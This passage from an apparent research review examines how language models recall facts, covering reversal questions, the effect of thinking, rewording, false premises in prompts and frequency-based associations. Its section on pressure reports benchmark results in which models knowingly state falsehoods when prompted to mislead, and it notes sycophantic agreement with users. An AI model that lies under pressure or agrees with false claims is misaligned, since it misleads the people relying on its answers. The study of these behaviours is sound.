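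Other experiments suggest that the two directions are stored separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that hide words in a sentence and make the model fill them in. One model trained this way answered reverse questions about invented celebrities with 86.4% accuracy, and another with 45.0%. Accuracy fell to 0% when training never hid the first-named item, so that the model never had to predict it. Even in the successful models, the internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, as though each direction were stored separately. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) likewise attributes reversal failures to the left-to-right order of training, and rules out a failure to understand inverse relations. Models trained on facts in both orders did almost equally well in both directions.

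GPT-5's 74% may therefore mean that its training data gave most of these facts in both orders. Where it fails, the reverse version could be missing from what the model has stored. Whether that is a recall failure depends on whether "Oasis first played at the Boardwalk" and "the band that first played at the Boardwalk was Oasis" count as one fact or two. WikiProfile assumes they are one fact for a text model, as they are for a person, but this is an open question.

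### Why thinking helps with simple facts

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall without it, compared with less than 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. It helped most where recall without thinking was worst. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which shrank the gap between them from 9 points to 2. Perhaps the model lists candidate answers and then checks each one in the direction it learned the fact, though Calderon and colleagues didn't test this.

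Thinking surprisingly helps models recall facts, even though there is nothing to work out. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Thinking to Recall*, using three models whose thinking they could switch on and off. They used two sets of 1,000 mostly simple questions, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions, and sampled up to 100 answers to each question. With thinking on, all three models gave correct answers that they hardly ever gave with it off. Thinking helped no more on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones.

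Part of the gain from thinking comes from the extra computation, regardless of what the text contains. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with filler of the same length, made by repeating the sentence "Let me think." Accuracy on a single try still rose from 20.6% with thinking off to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. One copy of the sentence helped less than many, so the gain didn't come only from being in thinking mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit increased until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined. Asked what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the correct year, after a long run of filler.

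Most of the remaining gain comes from related facts that the model writes down before answering, an effect Gekhman and colleagues call factual priming. They extracted these facts from the model's thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest as context with thinking switched off. This recovered most of the benefit, and filler of similar length helped much less. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong man when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, but correctly named Birendra when given its own list of the first nine.

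Sometimes the model invents these intermediate facts. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in the thinking. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the intermediate facts were correct, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably lead to more invented facts and more wrong answers, so these gaps overstate the harm. But attempts with invented facts still did worse than other attempts at the same question. Gekhman and colleagues estimated that keeping only the attempts whose stated facts were all correct would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions.

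Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step doesn't reliably have the same effect. It made the Gemma 3 models more likely to give at least one right answer in eight attempts but less consistent, which looks more like trying many answers than like better recall. The models trained to think became more consistent.

### Could the context give the answer away?

The claim that GPT-5 encodes 95% of the facts depends on tasks that supply at least 30 words of the original article. If a model can use that passage to guess a fact it hasn't stored, WikiProfile counts the fact as stored, which weakens its main conclusion.

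Calderon and colleagues told the model that selected the facts to reject any answer a reader could guess, such as "South Africa" after a mention of an airline based in Johannesburg. Names like Bobby Paterson are hard to guess from any passage. The smallest Gemma model saw the same passages and encoded only 14% of the facts, so most answers can't be obvious. Still, a larger model will guess better, and if it makes the same correct guess every time, it will meet the requirement that more than half its answers be correct.

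Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, ran a more direct test with a much smaller hint, the first token of the right answer. Across 16 open models, the hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had more than one token. However, someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" could guess Paris without knowing it. To find out how much the models were guessing, Sok and colleagues also gave four of them wrong beginnings that suited the type of answer and were about as probable as the right one, such as "L" for London. The models continued the right beginning with more confidence than the wrong one in 60% to 67% of cases, against 50% by chance. They must therefore have held some information about the answer beyond the hint, but the preference is modest, and some of the corrected answers may well have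 been guesses.

WikiProfile has no comparable control. One could be made by giving the models matched passages with a detail changed so that they point to a different answer. A rough calculation shows how much guessing could affect the results. Suppose that the passage lets GPT-5 guess half of the facts it doesn't store, which seems generous. The 4.7% of facts counted as not encoded would then be only half of the missing ones, and GPT-5 would store about 91% of the facts instead of 95%. Without thinking, GPT-5 didn't know 38% of the facts, so missing facts would account for about a quarter of those failures, and recall would still be the main problem. With thinking, only about 16% remained unknown. If thinking recovered none of the guessed facts, slightly more than half of that 16% would be missing facts, and recall would no longer be the main problem.

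### Other facts and newer models

Wikipedia is a favourable source because its facts are relatively prominent, and Calderon and colleagues kept only those with a single answer that doesn't change over time. The results therefore don't apply to questions about who currently holds an office, and they reveal little about recall of a village's history or a small company's staff, facts that may not be stored at all. The choice of questions makes a large difference even among well-documented facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash directly recalled 45% of the WikiProfile facts, which meant passing four questions on each, but without thinking it got only 20.6% right on SimpleQA-Verified, a deliberately difficult set.

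The newest models in the study are Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, and developers have released several stronger ones since. GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-5 on both encoding and recall. Sok and colleagues tested 16 models and found that the hint corrected 40–50% of errors in all but the three weakest, even in models with 70 billion weights or more. Bigger models made fewer mistakes, but about the same share of them was recoverable. Those were all older open models, and training methods have changed since. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, adds no new knowledge but can make the model reliably recall, without thinking, facts it previously produced only occasionally. Such training could sharply reduce recall failures while the stored facts stay the same, so the percentages for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 shouldn't be applied to their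 successors without a new test.

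## How the wording and context of a question change the answer

Reversing a question can change a model's answer, and so can rephrasing it, putting a false sentence before it or telling the model to mislead somebody. Researchers measure these effects by keeping the fact the same and changing only the text around it.

### Rewording the question

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 text models on questions that GPT-4.1-mini had reworded in several ways, changing the sentence structure or tone. Automatic checks removed rewordings that changed the meaning, and human annotators agreed with those checks on 92–98% of a sample of about 1,250 pairs. The models always output the most likely token, so random sampling couldn't change an answer. Graders marked each answer to a factual question as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

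A small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, got 16.9% right on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When Faghih and colleagues took the most common grade across all the wordings of each question, the score was again 16.9%, but 23.1% of the questions got a different grade than they had with the original wording. The score can stay the same because answers that change from wrong to right offset those that change from right to wrong.

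| Questions | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Right | Right |
| 5 and 6 | Right | Wrong |
| 7 and 8 | Wrong | Right |
| 9 and 10 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Score | 6 out of 10 | 6 out of 10 |

Both wordings score 60%, but four answers changed. The model was right both times on only four questions, and at least once on eight.

The rates that Faghih and colleagues report imply that Qwen gained or lost a correct answer on only about half of the 23.1% of questions whose grade changed. About 5.7% of all questions went from correct to wrong or unanswered, and about 5.7% went the other way. The rest switched between a wrong answer and no answer. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, was also affected, though less. On SimpleQA, a difficult set of factual questions, its score hardly moved, from 38.3% to 38.4%, but the grade changed for 13.9% of questions. It answered only 25.0% of them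 correctly under every wording.

Some rewordings are much harder for models than others. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a small model to write rewordings that keep a question's meaning but cause wrong answers. They used only questions that the tested model had already answered correctly. On SimpleQuestions, another factual set, GPT-5 got about 10% of these questions wrong after one rewording, and about 25% wrong in at least one of five rewordings. These figures are closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary user would see. Because the test started from correct answers, they also leave out any wrong answers that rewording would have corrected.

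### Why WikiProfile found no effect

WikiProfile found no significant effect from rewording, which is compatible with the paraphrase studies. Calderon and colleagues compared the whole distribution of a model's scores on questions worded like the Wikipedia article with the distribution on conversational versions. This kind of test can show that neither style is harder on average, but it would miss changes in individual answers that leave the distribution the same, as in the ten-question example.

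The measured effect of rewording also depends on how answers are chosen. Calderon and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question, whereas Faghih and colleagues took the most likely one. Suppose a rewording lowers the probability of "Canberra" from 0.52 to 0.48 and raises that of "Sydney" from 0.48 to 0.52. The expected number of correct answers in eight falls only from 4.2 to 3.8, but the most likely answer changes from right to wrong. Calderon and colleagues also left non-answers out of their scores, which hides changes that involve a non-answer, as half of Qwen's did. They used two wordings instead of several, and their facts are probably more familiar than SimpleQA's.

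These differences could explain the whole disagreement, but confirming that would require comparing WikiProfile's two wordings question by question. The comparison would need a baseline, because answers sampled at temperature 1 vary even when the wording stays the same.

### Being right every time

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested repeats and variants together. Their benchmark has 136 families of four similar prompts, all meant to be easy for people. The variants rename things, reorder clauses or alter a picture, and some have a different correct answer, so they are not strict paraphrases. Each model answered every prompt six times. The score for a family is the probability that four responses drawn from the six for each prompt, 16 in all, are all correct:

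$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

where $c_j$ is the number of correct responses to prompt $j$. This is a severe measure. If a model gets 23 of its 24 responses right, the one prompt with a miss contributes 5/15, and the family's score drops to 33%.

The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try, but their family scores averaged 86%. The leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and had a family score of 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind it on a single try but 29.4 points behind on family score.

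A model that lacked some ability would tend to fail several prompts in a family. The 12 best models rarely did. Their family scores were only 2 to 8 points higher than they would have been if failures on the four prompts were unrelated, and most families with any failure had failures on just one prompt. Failing one prompt was therefore weak evidence that the model couldn't do the task.

It is unclear how far this carries over to factual recall. More than half the prompts include a picture, and errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues also kept only prompts that at least one model had failed, so the scores don't measure how often a chatbot will get a capital city wrong.

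### When the prompt contradicts the weights

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models prompts that began with a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital of Poland. A model that answers "Warsaw" has to be drawing on its weights, since the prompt only supplies "London".

Across the models, the answer stored in the weights prevailed over the false one in the prompt about 30% of the time for capitals, 58% for official languages and 7% for company headquarters. A low figure could mean either that the model followed the prompt over a stored answer or that it had no stored answer. Fouilhé and colleagues therefore also tested recall without the false statement. Models with at least 1.4 billion weights could recall at least 85% of the capitals and official languages, so for those facts they usually had a stored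 answer that conflicted with the prompt. The GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models could recall none of the book authors, so their agreement with a false author shows only that they had no other answer.

Larger models relied more on their weights, but the wording of the prompt could matter more than model size. In Qwen3-14B, the share of answers that came from the weights differed by 95 percentage points between an ordinary question and an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". Post-training had no consistent effect. For capitals, it raised the share by 41 points in one version of the Ministral-3 models and lowered it by 14 points in another.

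Adding a fluent passage in support of the false claim made all 31 models more likely to repeat it. An irrelevant passage sometimes did the same. Placing a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's rate of answers from the prompt from 29% to 93%. The same paragraph lowered the rate in some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, by as much as 39 percentage points. Results from one template therefore do not show whether a model generally relies on its prompt or its memory.

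"London" isn't clearly a mistake. It's unclear from the prompt whether the question is about the world or the sentence before it, and someone taking a reading test would answer "London" while knowing that the capital is Warsaw. Sometimes a model can only be right by following the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of the men's football World Cup. A model trained before the 2026 final would name Argentina as champions unless the prompt mentioned that Spain had won. Gemini 3 was wrong to reject the prompt when Karpathy gave it the correct date.

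### Pressure to give a false answer

A user who insists that Australia's capital is Sydney adds a false statement to the context, perhaps several times, which can make the model more likely to repeat it. Post-training may add to this effect if people tend to prefer responses that agree with them. If the model then agrees, its last answer is poor evidence of what its weights hold. Its answer to a neutral question in a new conversation would be better evidence.

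Some newer models resist false claims more often. According to a blog summary, *claude mythos alignment welfare system card* (2026), Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview was the most likely of its models to challenge a false premise in a question. Correcting one false premise is probably easier than sticking to an answer through a long argument.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's neutral answers with its answers under pressure. Each of its 1,500 examples is built around a claim with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement. In separate prompts, the model gets the plain question three times and, for yes-or-no claims, two related questions. If its neutral answers disagree with each other, Ren and colleagues record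 that it has no belief about the claim. If the neutral answers agree and the answer under pressure contradicts them, the researchers count that answer as a lie. They measure accuracy separately, by comparing the neutral answer with the truth.

In the 2025 paper, the rate of lies among ten leading models ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across a wider set, models trained with more computing power tended to answer neutral questions more accurately (a correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). Many false answers under pressure, whether or not they should be called lies, therefore came from models that could give the right answer with the same weights when asked plainly.

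Later scores are higher for some models. The best honesty scores on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses a private set of 500 examples, are about 96%. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking scores 95.3%, and GPT-4o scores 60.1%. The score is the share of responses that are not lies, so it also counts evasive responses and cases where the model has no consistent belief. Such cases make up about 25–35% of responses, and a model can score higher because its answers to neutral prompts keep changing. In 27% of the private examples, the system prompt supplies the relevant fact, so those examples don't test parametric knowledge.

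Progress since then has been uneven. Anthropic reported in 2026 that, in its tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed system prompts to make claims it knew to be false. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* tested seven newer models and found that two were much more honest than their computing power would predict, while most of the others fitted the old pattern.

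### Asking in another language

Translating a question changes all its words but not the fact it asks about, and will probably affect a model's answer more than a paraphrase would. Jang and colleagues' model could complete a sentence about a capital but failed when the same fact appeared as a list entry. A fact that appears only in Polish in a model's training data may be similarly hard for it to recall in English. Anthropic lists factual errors across languages as a separate test in one of its 2026 system cards.

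Comparing a model's answers between languages requires paraphrases within each language as a baseline, because rewording a question can change the answer even without translation. GPT-4.1's grades changed on 13.9% of SimpleQA questions when they were reworded in English, so a different answer in Polish doesn't by itself show that the language caused the difference. Graders also have to accept local forms of names, or they will count "Warszawa" for Warsaw as an error.

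### Stable errors and unstable knowledge

If a model gives the same answer to different wordings of a question, that is some evidence that the answer is correct. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, cite earlier findings that labels which stay the same across wordings are more likely to be right, while wrong labels tend to vary. They trained models to give the answer they already gave to most wordings, without showing them the correct answers, and the models' average score on 11 sets of classification tasks rose by about 9%. Scores could only have improved this way if the majority answer was often right. But this training also reinforces any error that most wordings produce.

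Models can be consistently wrong on hard factual questions. GPT-4.1-mini had one of the lowest mismatch rates on SimpleQA, 6.9%, although 80% of its answers to the original questions were wrong. Only about half of its correct answers stayed correct under every rewording. Qwen-2.5 7B had an even lower rate, 1.8%, because it declined to answer 97% of the time. These rates don't count changes from one wrong answer to another, such as from "Sydney" to "Melbourne", because both are graded incorrect.

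Answers that change with the wording are harder to interpret. Faghih and colleagues treat a correct answer under at least one wording as strong evidence that the model has stored the fact, because a random guess among thousands of cities would almost never be right. But a model with partial information would guess from a much shorter list. If it picked at random from ten Australian cities, it would give the correct answer, Canberra, at least once in eight tries 57% of the time, and at least three times only 4% of the time. Three correct answers in eight would therefore be decent evidence of something stored, even though most of the model's answers were wrong. On a yes-or-no question, random guessing would give three or more correct answers in eight 86% of the time.

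Faghih and colleagues also tried to recover such facts by having models reword each question before answering. On SimpleQA, GPT-3.5's share of correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so rewording mostly made it answer more often. GPT-4.1's share of correct answers rose by 2.4 points with almost no increase in wrong answers, which looks more like better recall.

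## Answers that follow associations in the training data

If a model answers "Sydney" however it is asked for Australia's capital, the likely cause is an association from its training data. Testing this explanation requires knowing what text the model was trained on. Most developers keep that secret, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes Dolma, the training data for its OLMo models, so outsiders can count what is in it.

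### Counting names and facts

In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two OLMo models. They drew people, places, organisations, artworks and products at random from Wikidata and counted how often each appeared in the training data. The counts included alternative names but left out ambiguous ones such as "us" for the United States. For each of the five types, they kept the 200 least mentioned and the 200 most mentioned, 2,000 in all.

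The two models then rated each item's popularity, either by scoring it from 0 to 1,000 or by picking the more popular of two items. The ranking built from the larger model's picks correlated at 0.80 with the mention counts, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The smaller model's ranking correlated at 0.74, and Wikipedia page views, an outside measure of popularity, at 0.76.

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow the training data more closely than they follow Wikipedia popularity. Their figures support a weaker claim, because they compare the judgments and the page views with mention counts but not with each other. Using only the most and least mentioned items also raises the correlations. The larger model's correlation with mention counts falls to an average of 0.51 among the 200 most mentioned items of each type, and to 0.31 among the 200 least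 mentioned. The correlation between page views and mention counts is only 0.10 among the least mentioned, so for obscure names the model's judgments do seem to reflect something about the training data that page views don't.

A fact connects two things, so counting single names is not enough. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often a subject and its object, such as France and Paris, appeared in the same stretch of training text. They then measured how cleanly the model represents the relation between them. Let $s$ be the internal state at the subject's name and $o$ the state that produces the answer. A relation is cleanly represented if a single matrix $W$ and a single vector $b$, fitted on eight examples, also work for the other pairs:

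$$o \approx Ws + b$$

If the formula holds, a calculated change to the state for Miles Davis should make the model answer that he played the guitar instead of the trumpet. The share of such edits that worked correlated more strongly with how often the subject and object appeared together in the training data (0.82) than with how often the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) appeared. In OLMo-7B, edits worked more than 90% of the time on average for relations whose pairs had appeared together at least about 1,000 times. For the smaller OLMo-1B, the threshold was about 4,000 times.

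A model can answer correctly without a clean representation. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although the edits worked for only 44% and a star and its constellation had appeared together in the training data just 21 times on average.

The number of training documents containing a fact also predicts whether a model gets it right. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages and found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of this number and the probability of a correct answer. Individual facts are harder to predict. The best cut-off for English, 108 documents, predicted whether an answer was right with 82% accuracy, but the model got about 80% right in English, so assuming every answer was right would have been nearly as accurate.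 In Catalan, the model answered 384 facts correctly despite counts below the cut-off, largely because it had learned them from English text.

Newer models still recall more facts about popular subjects. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 recalled 24% of the facts about the least documented subjects and 39% about the best documented. The accuracy of its statements differed much less, at 76% for the least documented subjects and 79% for the best documented.

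### Why counts cannot separate the two explanations

Each text that mentions Canberra and Australia together gives a model another chance to learn which city is the capital, but it also strengthens the bare association between the two names. A model should therefore answer questions about frequently mentioned facts correctly more often, whether it has learned the relation or only the association. Counting these texts doesn't show which it has learned, since a report of a flood in Canberra, Australia adds as much to the count as a sentence saying that Canberra is the capital. Questions on which the more familiar answer is wrong provide better evidence.

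Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, examined the mistakes of several models, including an old version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5. They asked the models for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. Between 40% and 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were more popular than the right one, meaning that more language editions of Wikipedia had a page on them. The effect was clearest for birthplaces, where the model kept naming the same well-known cities. It was weak for films, where the median wrong director had pages in 5 languages and the median right director for the same films had pages in 21.

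Correct answers were even more closely associated with the question. A film and a correctly named director appeared together in a median of nine Wikipedia articles, compared with two for a film and a wrongly named director. A strong association is therefore more often a sign of a right answer than a wrong one.

### Comparing rivers, cities and buildings

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, tested whether models answer from associations or from their own knowledge. They asked models which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for the length of each. If a model picks the Danube over the Nile but gives a greater length for the Nile, it can't have based its choice on those lengths.

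Researchers asked ten open models, with between 1 and 32 billion weights, to compare pairs of items on ten kinds of measurement, including the populations of cities, the heights of buildings and the hotness of peppers. They asked about each pair in six wordings, three of which asked for the smaller item, and with the items in both orders. Few of these pairs are compared anywhere on the web, so the models could hardly have memorised the answers.

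The models' stated numbers ranked the pairs correctly much more often than their direct choices did. When choosing directly, the smallest models did barely better than chance. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much bigger models but chose correctly less often, so lack of knowledge can't explain their mistakes. When a reply contained several numbers, Lehmann and colleagues used the one closest to the truth, which makes the stated numbers look more accurate. But they had asked for very short replies, so this probably made little difference.

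What else could the choices depend on? Lehmann and colleagues tested three cues.

- **Popularity** is how often people view pages about the item.
- **Order** is which of the two names comes first in the question.
- **Co-occurrence** is whether the name tends to appear near words such as "largest" or "tallest", which they estimated from a separate set of word embeddings. By this measure Palermo, with about 674,000 people, looks larger than Islamabad, with about 1.9 million.

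Cues often lead to the right answer. The more popular of two countries was also the more populous in 68% of pairs, and the more popular of two cities in 63%, so a model that always chose the more popular city would seem to know something about populations. Among chemical elements, the same rule would pick the higher atomic number only 24% of the time, because the famous elements, such as hydrogen and carbon, have low atomic numbers.

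Lehmann and colleagues therefore built a balanced set of questions. They labelled each question by whether popularity, order, co-occurrence and the model's own numbers each pointed to the right answer, which gives $2^4 = 16$ combinations, and kept the same number of questions from each combination. In this set, always choosing the more popular item scores exactly 50%, and when popularity is right, each of the other three is right half the time. For Qwen3-32B, only 90 of the 4,704 questions about countries remained after balancing.

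They measured the influence of each cue with a risk ratio:

$$RR = \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{cue points to it})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{cue points away from it})}$$

A ratio of 1 means the cue makes no difference. If a model were right 80% of the time with the larger item in its favoured position and 40% of the time otherwise, the ratio for order would be 2.

| What points to the right answer | Risk ratio |
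|---|---|
| Order | Almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B, and the strongest of the three cues in every model |
| Popularity | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Co-occurrence | About 1.05 to 1.15 |
| The model's own numbers | Around 1.5 for the largest models |

Popularity and co-occurrence had small effects. The strongest cue was the order of the two names in the prompt, which is unrelated to how often the training data mentions a river. Much of what looks like a false association in these comparisons is therefore an effect of the prompt, and swapping the two names reveals it.

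Risk ratios are a poor way to compare models of different sizes because they depend on the starting rate. A gain of 20 percentage points gives a ratio of 1.5 from a start of 40%, but only 1.33 from 60%. To compare model sizes, Lehmann and colleagues instead fitted a simple formula that predicted each model's choices from the three cues alone. For the smallest models, the formula predicted the choices better than the models' own numbers did. For the 32-billion-parameter models, the models' own numbers predicted the choices slightly better than the formula did.

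The larger models also followed their numbers mainly when the two numbers were far apart or accurate, and otherwise relied on the cues. The 1-billion-parameter models showed almost no such pattern. Some of the larger models' use of cues was sensible, since a model that only roughly knows two cities' populations may do well to guess the more famous city.

Thinking raised the accuracy of the three Qwen3 models' choices by 5 to 9 percentage points and increased how often those choices agreed with the models' own numbers by nearly the same amount. It also made the effects of all three cues negligible in the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions, but order still had a large effect in the smallest. In many cases, however, the models seemed to choose an answer first and then write numbers to support it, rather than look up two numbers and compare them.

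One example also raises doubts about what "its own numbers" means. When asked directly, Qwen3-32B put Mount Davis at 2,160 metres and Grand Colombier at 1,686. The real heights are 979 and 1,534. While thinking about which was lower, it wrote 1,482 and 1,547 and correctly chose Mount Davis. The study counted this choice as contradicting the model's knowledge, although it agreed with the numbers the model had just written. A model may not store a single height for each mountain.

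These models date from 2024 and 2025 and are small compared with those behind today's chatbots, where the effects may differ in size. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. Each model had to choose which of two similar scientists matched a description that fitted both except for one fact. For example, if the choices are Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, a physicist who did not formulate special relativity must be Fermi. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, and models made many of the errors even when they could answer separate questions about the relevant facts. This suggests that strong associations still mislead some large models, but nobody outside the companies can count the associations in their training data.

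### Changing the training data

Changing how often names appear in the training data can show whether frequency causes such errors. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained small models from scratch on ordinary text mixed with some invented comparison sentences. Asked whether France or Brazil is larger, a model that goes by frequency should wrongly choose France, which has 211.5 million mentions in the OLMo-2 data against 67.3 million for Brazil. Early in training, the small models' choices followed frequency. Later they followed the order of the names, and finally, given enough comparison sentences, the true areas.

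When Chan and colleagues selected training text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the models relied much less on frequency early on and learned to make correct comparisons sooner. This is evidence that uneven mentions caused the reliance on frequency, although the selection also changed the text's subject matter, which may have contributed.

The same stages appeared in OLMo-2 models trained only on natural text. At the earliest checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter version, name frequency best predicted the model's choices in 15 of 18 tasks. Partial knowledge is unlikely to explain this, because the 15 included eight of the nine tasks that asked for the smaller value, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. The 13- and 32-billion-parameter versions later learned to compare the areas of countries, but the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions never stopped relying on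 order.

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave three existing models further training on pairs of invented people who shared several facts, and varied how often one shared fact appeared with one of them. The more often it did, the more that fact later pushed the model towards that person, even though it was true of both. The effect was about ten times as large in Ministral-3 as in Llama-3.2, so exposure alone doesn't determine how strongly a model will respond.

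### Famous wrong options in multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice tests can also show whether a model picks a familiar name over the right answer. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) changed only the wrong options for each question. The table gives the percentage of right answers on one set of questions.

| Model | Wrong options chosen at random | All more popular than the right answer | All less popular |
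|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0 | 42.0 | 41.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3 | 33.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1 | 58.7 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 55.4 | 64.6 |

When all the wrong options are more popular than the right one, Abdallah and colleagues stress a correlation of −0.89 between being right and the popularity of the chosen option. That number is misleading, because even random guessing would produce a strong negative correlation in this condition. Accuracy is a fairer test. Famous wrong options did not lower the accuracy of the three small models, perhaps because, as Abdallah and colleagues suggest, a famous name that doesn't fit the question is easy to rule out. Such options lowered the accuracy of Claude and Gemini by 6 to 7 points, which is better evidence of a modest bias towards popular options.

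In another test, five open models answered questions first without options and then as multiple choice. When all the wrong options were more popular than the right one, the models chose a wrong option 48% of the time on questions they had first answered correctly. Showing that popularity was the reason would require the same test with less popular wrong options.

### Judging altered photographs

Models can also answer from association rather than from what a picture shows. In *Mandela-Bench*, Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) made 1,507 altered versions of famous photographs, film stills and paintings, and tested whether 36 models that accept images noticed the changes. In one picture, a synthetic face replaces John F. Kennedy's. Asked who was in photographs altered like this, one model still named the original person in 72.7% of its answers.

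That could be a reasonable guess from the rest of the scene, or the model might not see the difference in the face. To check, Bao and colleagues showed the faces on their own. Kimi-K3, a large open model, could tell the replacement from the original in 55 of 119 cases. In those 55 cases, it still judged the whole altered photograph authentic 63.6% of the time. So it could often see the difference but didn't use it when the familiar scene was there.

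When the caption gave the true event and date, all 21 models that usually recognised the pictures and caught at least some forgeries identified what was wrong more often if the photograph was cropped. The gains were often small. Kimi-K3's rate rose from 2.1% to 8.3%, and GPT-5.6's from 13.1% to 16.6%.

Models also use the same stored associations about a period or event to detect forged pictures, and they rarely detect forgeries without them. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the problem in 79.2% of pictures with an impossible object, such as a jet airliner in a campaign print from 1900. When the change contradicted no known fact, as when one unnamed bystander was swapped for another, no model identified it more than 2% of the time.

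### Whether an association can be knowledge

Pre-training produces association and knowledge in the same way. Knowing a fact, for a model trained this way, may be no more than having a true association that reliably gives the right answer.

Whether an association gives correct answers depends on what it connects. A model that links "Australia" with "Sydney" will answer "Sydney" whether it is asked for the country's capital or its largest city. Linking "capital of Australia" with "Canberra" gives the right capital and does not affect its answer about the largest city. Similarly, a model that picks the country mentioned more often in its training data will choose France over Brazil whether it is asked for the larger country or the smaller, while a model that uses their areas will change its answer. Anyone can test a chatbot with such pairs of questions without seeing its training data.

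A strong association doesn't by itself show that a model answered from association alone. Tong and colleagues measured how much more readily a model linked a keyword in the question to one candidate answer than to the other, and the average difference was 0.34 for wrong answers and 0.32 for right ones. Errors seem to occur when a misleading association outweighs the evidence for the right answer. Examining the model's internals doesn't necessarily show whether it recalled a fact either, because false answers can resemble recall there too.

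How reliable a way of answering is also depends on the range of questions. A model that always picks the more popular item will usually be right about which of two cities has more people, but usually wrong about which of two elements has the higher atomic number. Few people would say that this model knows the cities' populations, even when it picks the right city. The case for knowledge is much stronger if a model still names Canberra as Australia's capital after the question is reworded, after Sydney is mentioned, and after a list of more famous cities is added.

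A stricter view is that knowing a fact includes being able to use it together with other facts. By that standard, a model that gives the right lengths for two rivers but picks the wrong one as longer only partly knows the lengths. Lehmann and colleagues' results fit either view. Under both views, the lengths a model states are a poor guide to which river it will pick, and a wrong pick is weak evidence that it would get the lengths wrong.

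## Reading factual knowledge from a model's internal states

When a model wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the answer doesn't show whether the model's internal states contained information pointing to Canberra. If the model's weights can be downloaded, researchers can record those states and train a probe to look for that information.

### Probes for true and false statements

The first probes of this kind sorted statements into true and false. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) recounts their early history. Burns and colleagues sorted statements without labelled examples in 2022, and Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers with labels in 2023. Levinstein and Herrmann found that these classifiers failed on negated versions of the same statements, which suggested that the classifiers had learned something other than truth. Marks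 and Tegmark, however, reported that a single weighted sum of a model's internal numbers could separate true from false statements across different topics and sentence structures.

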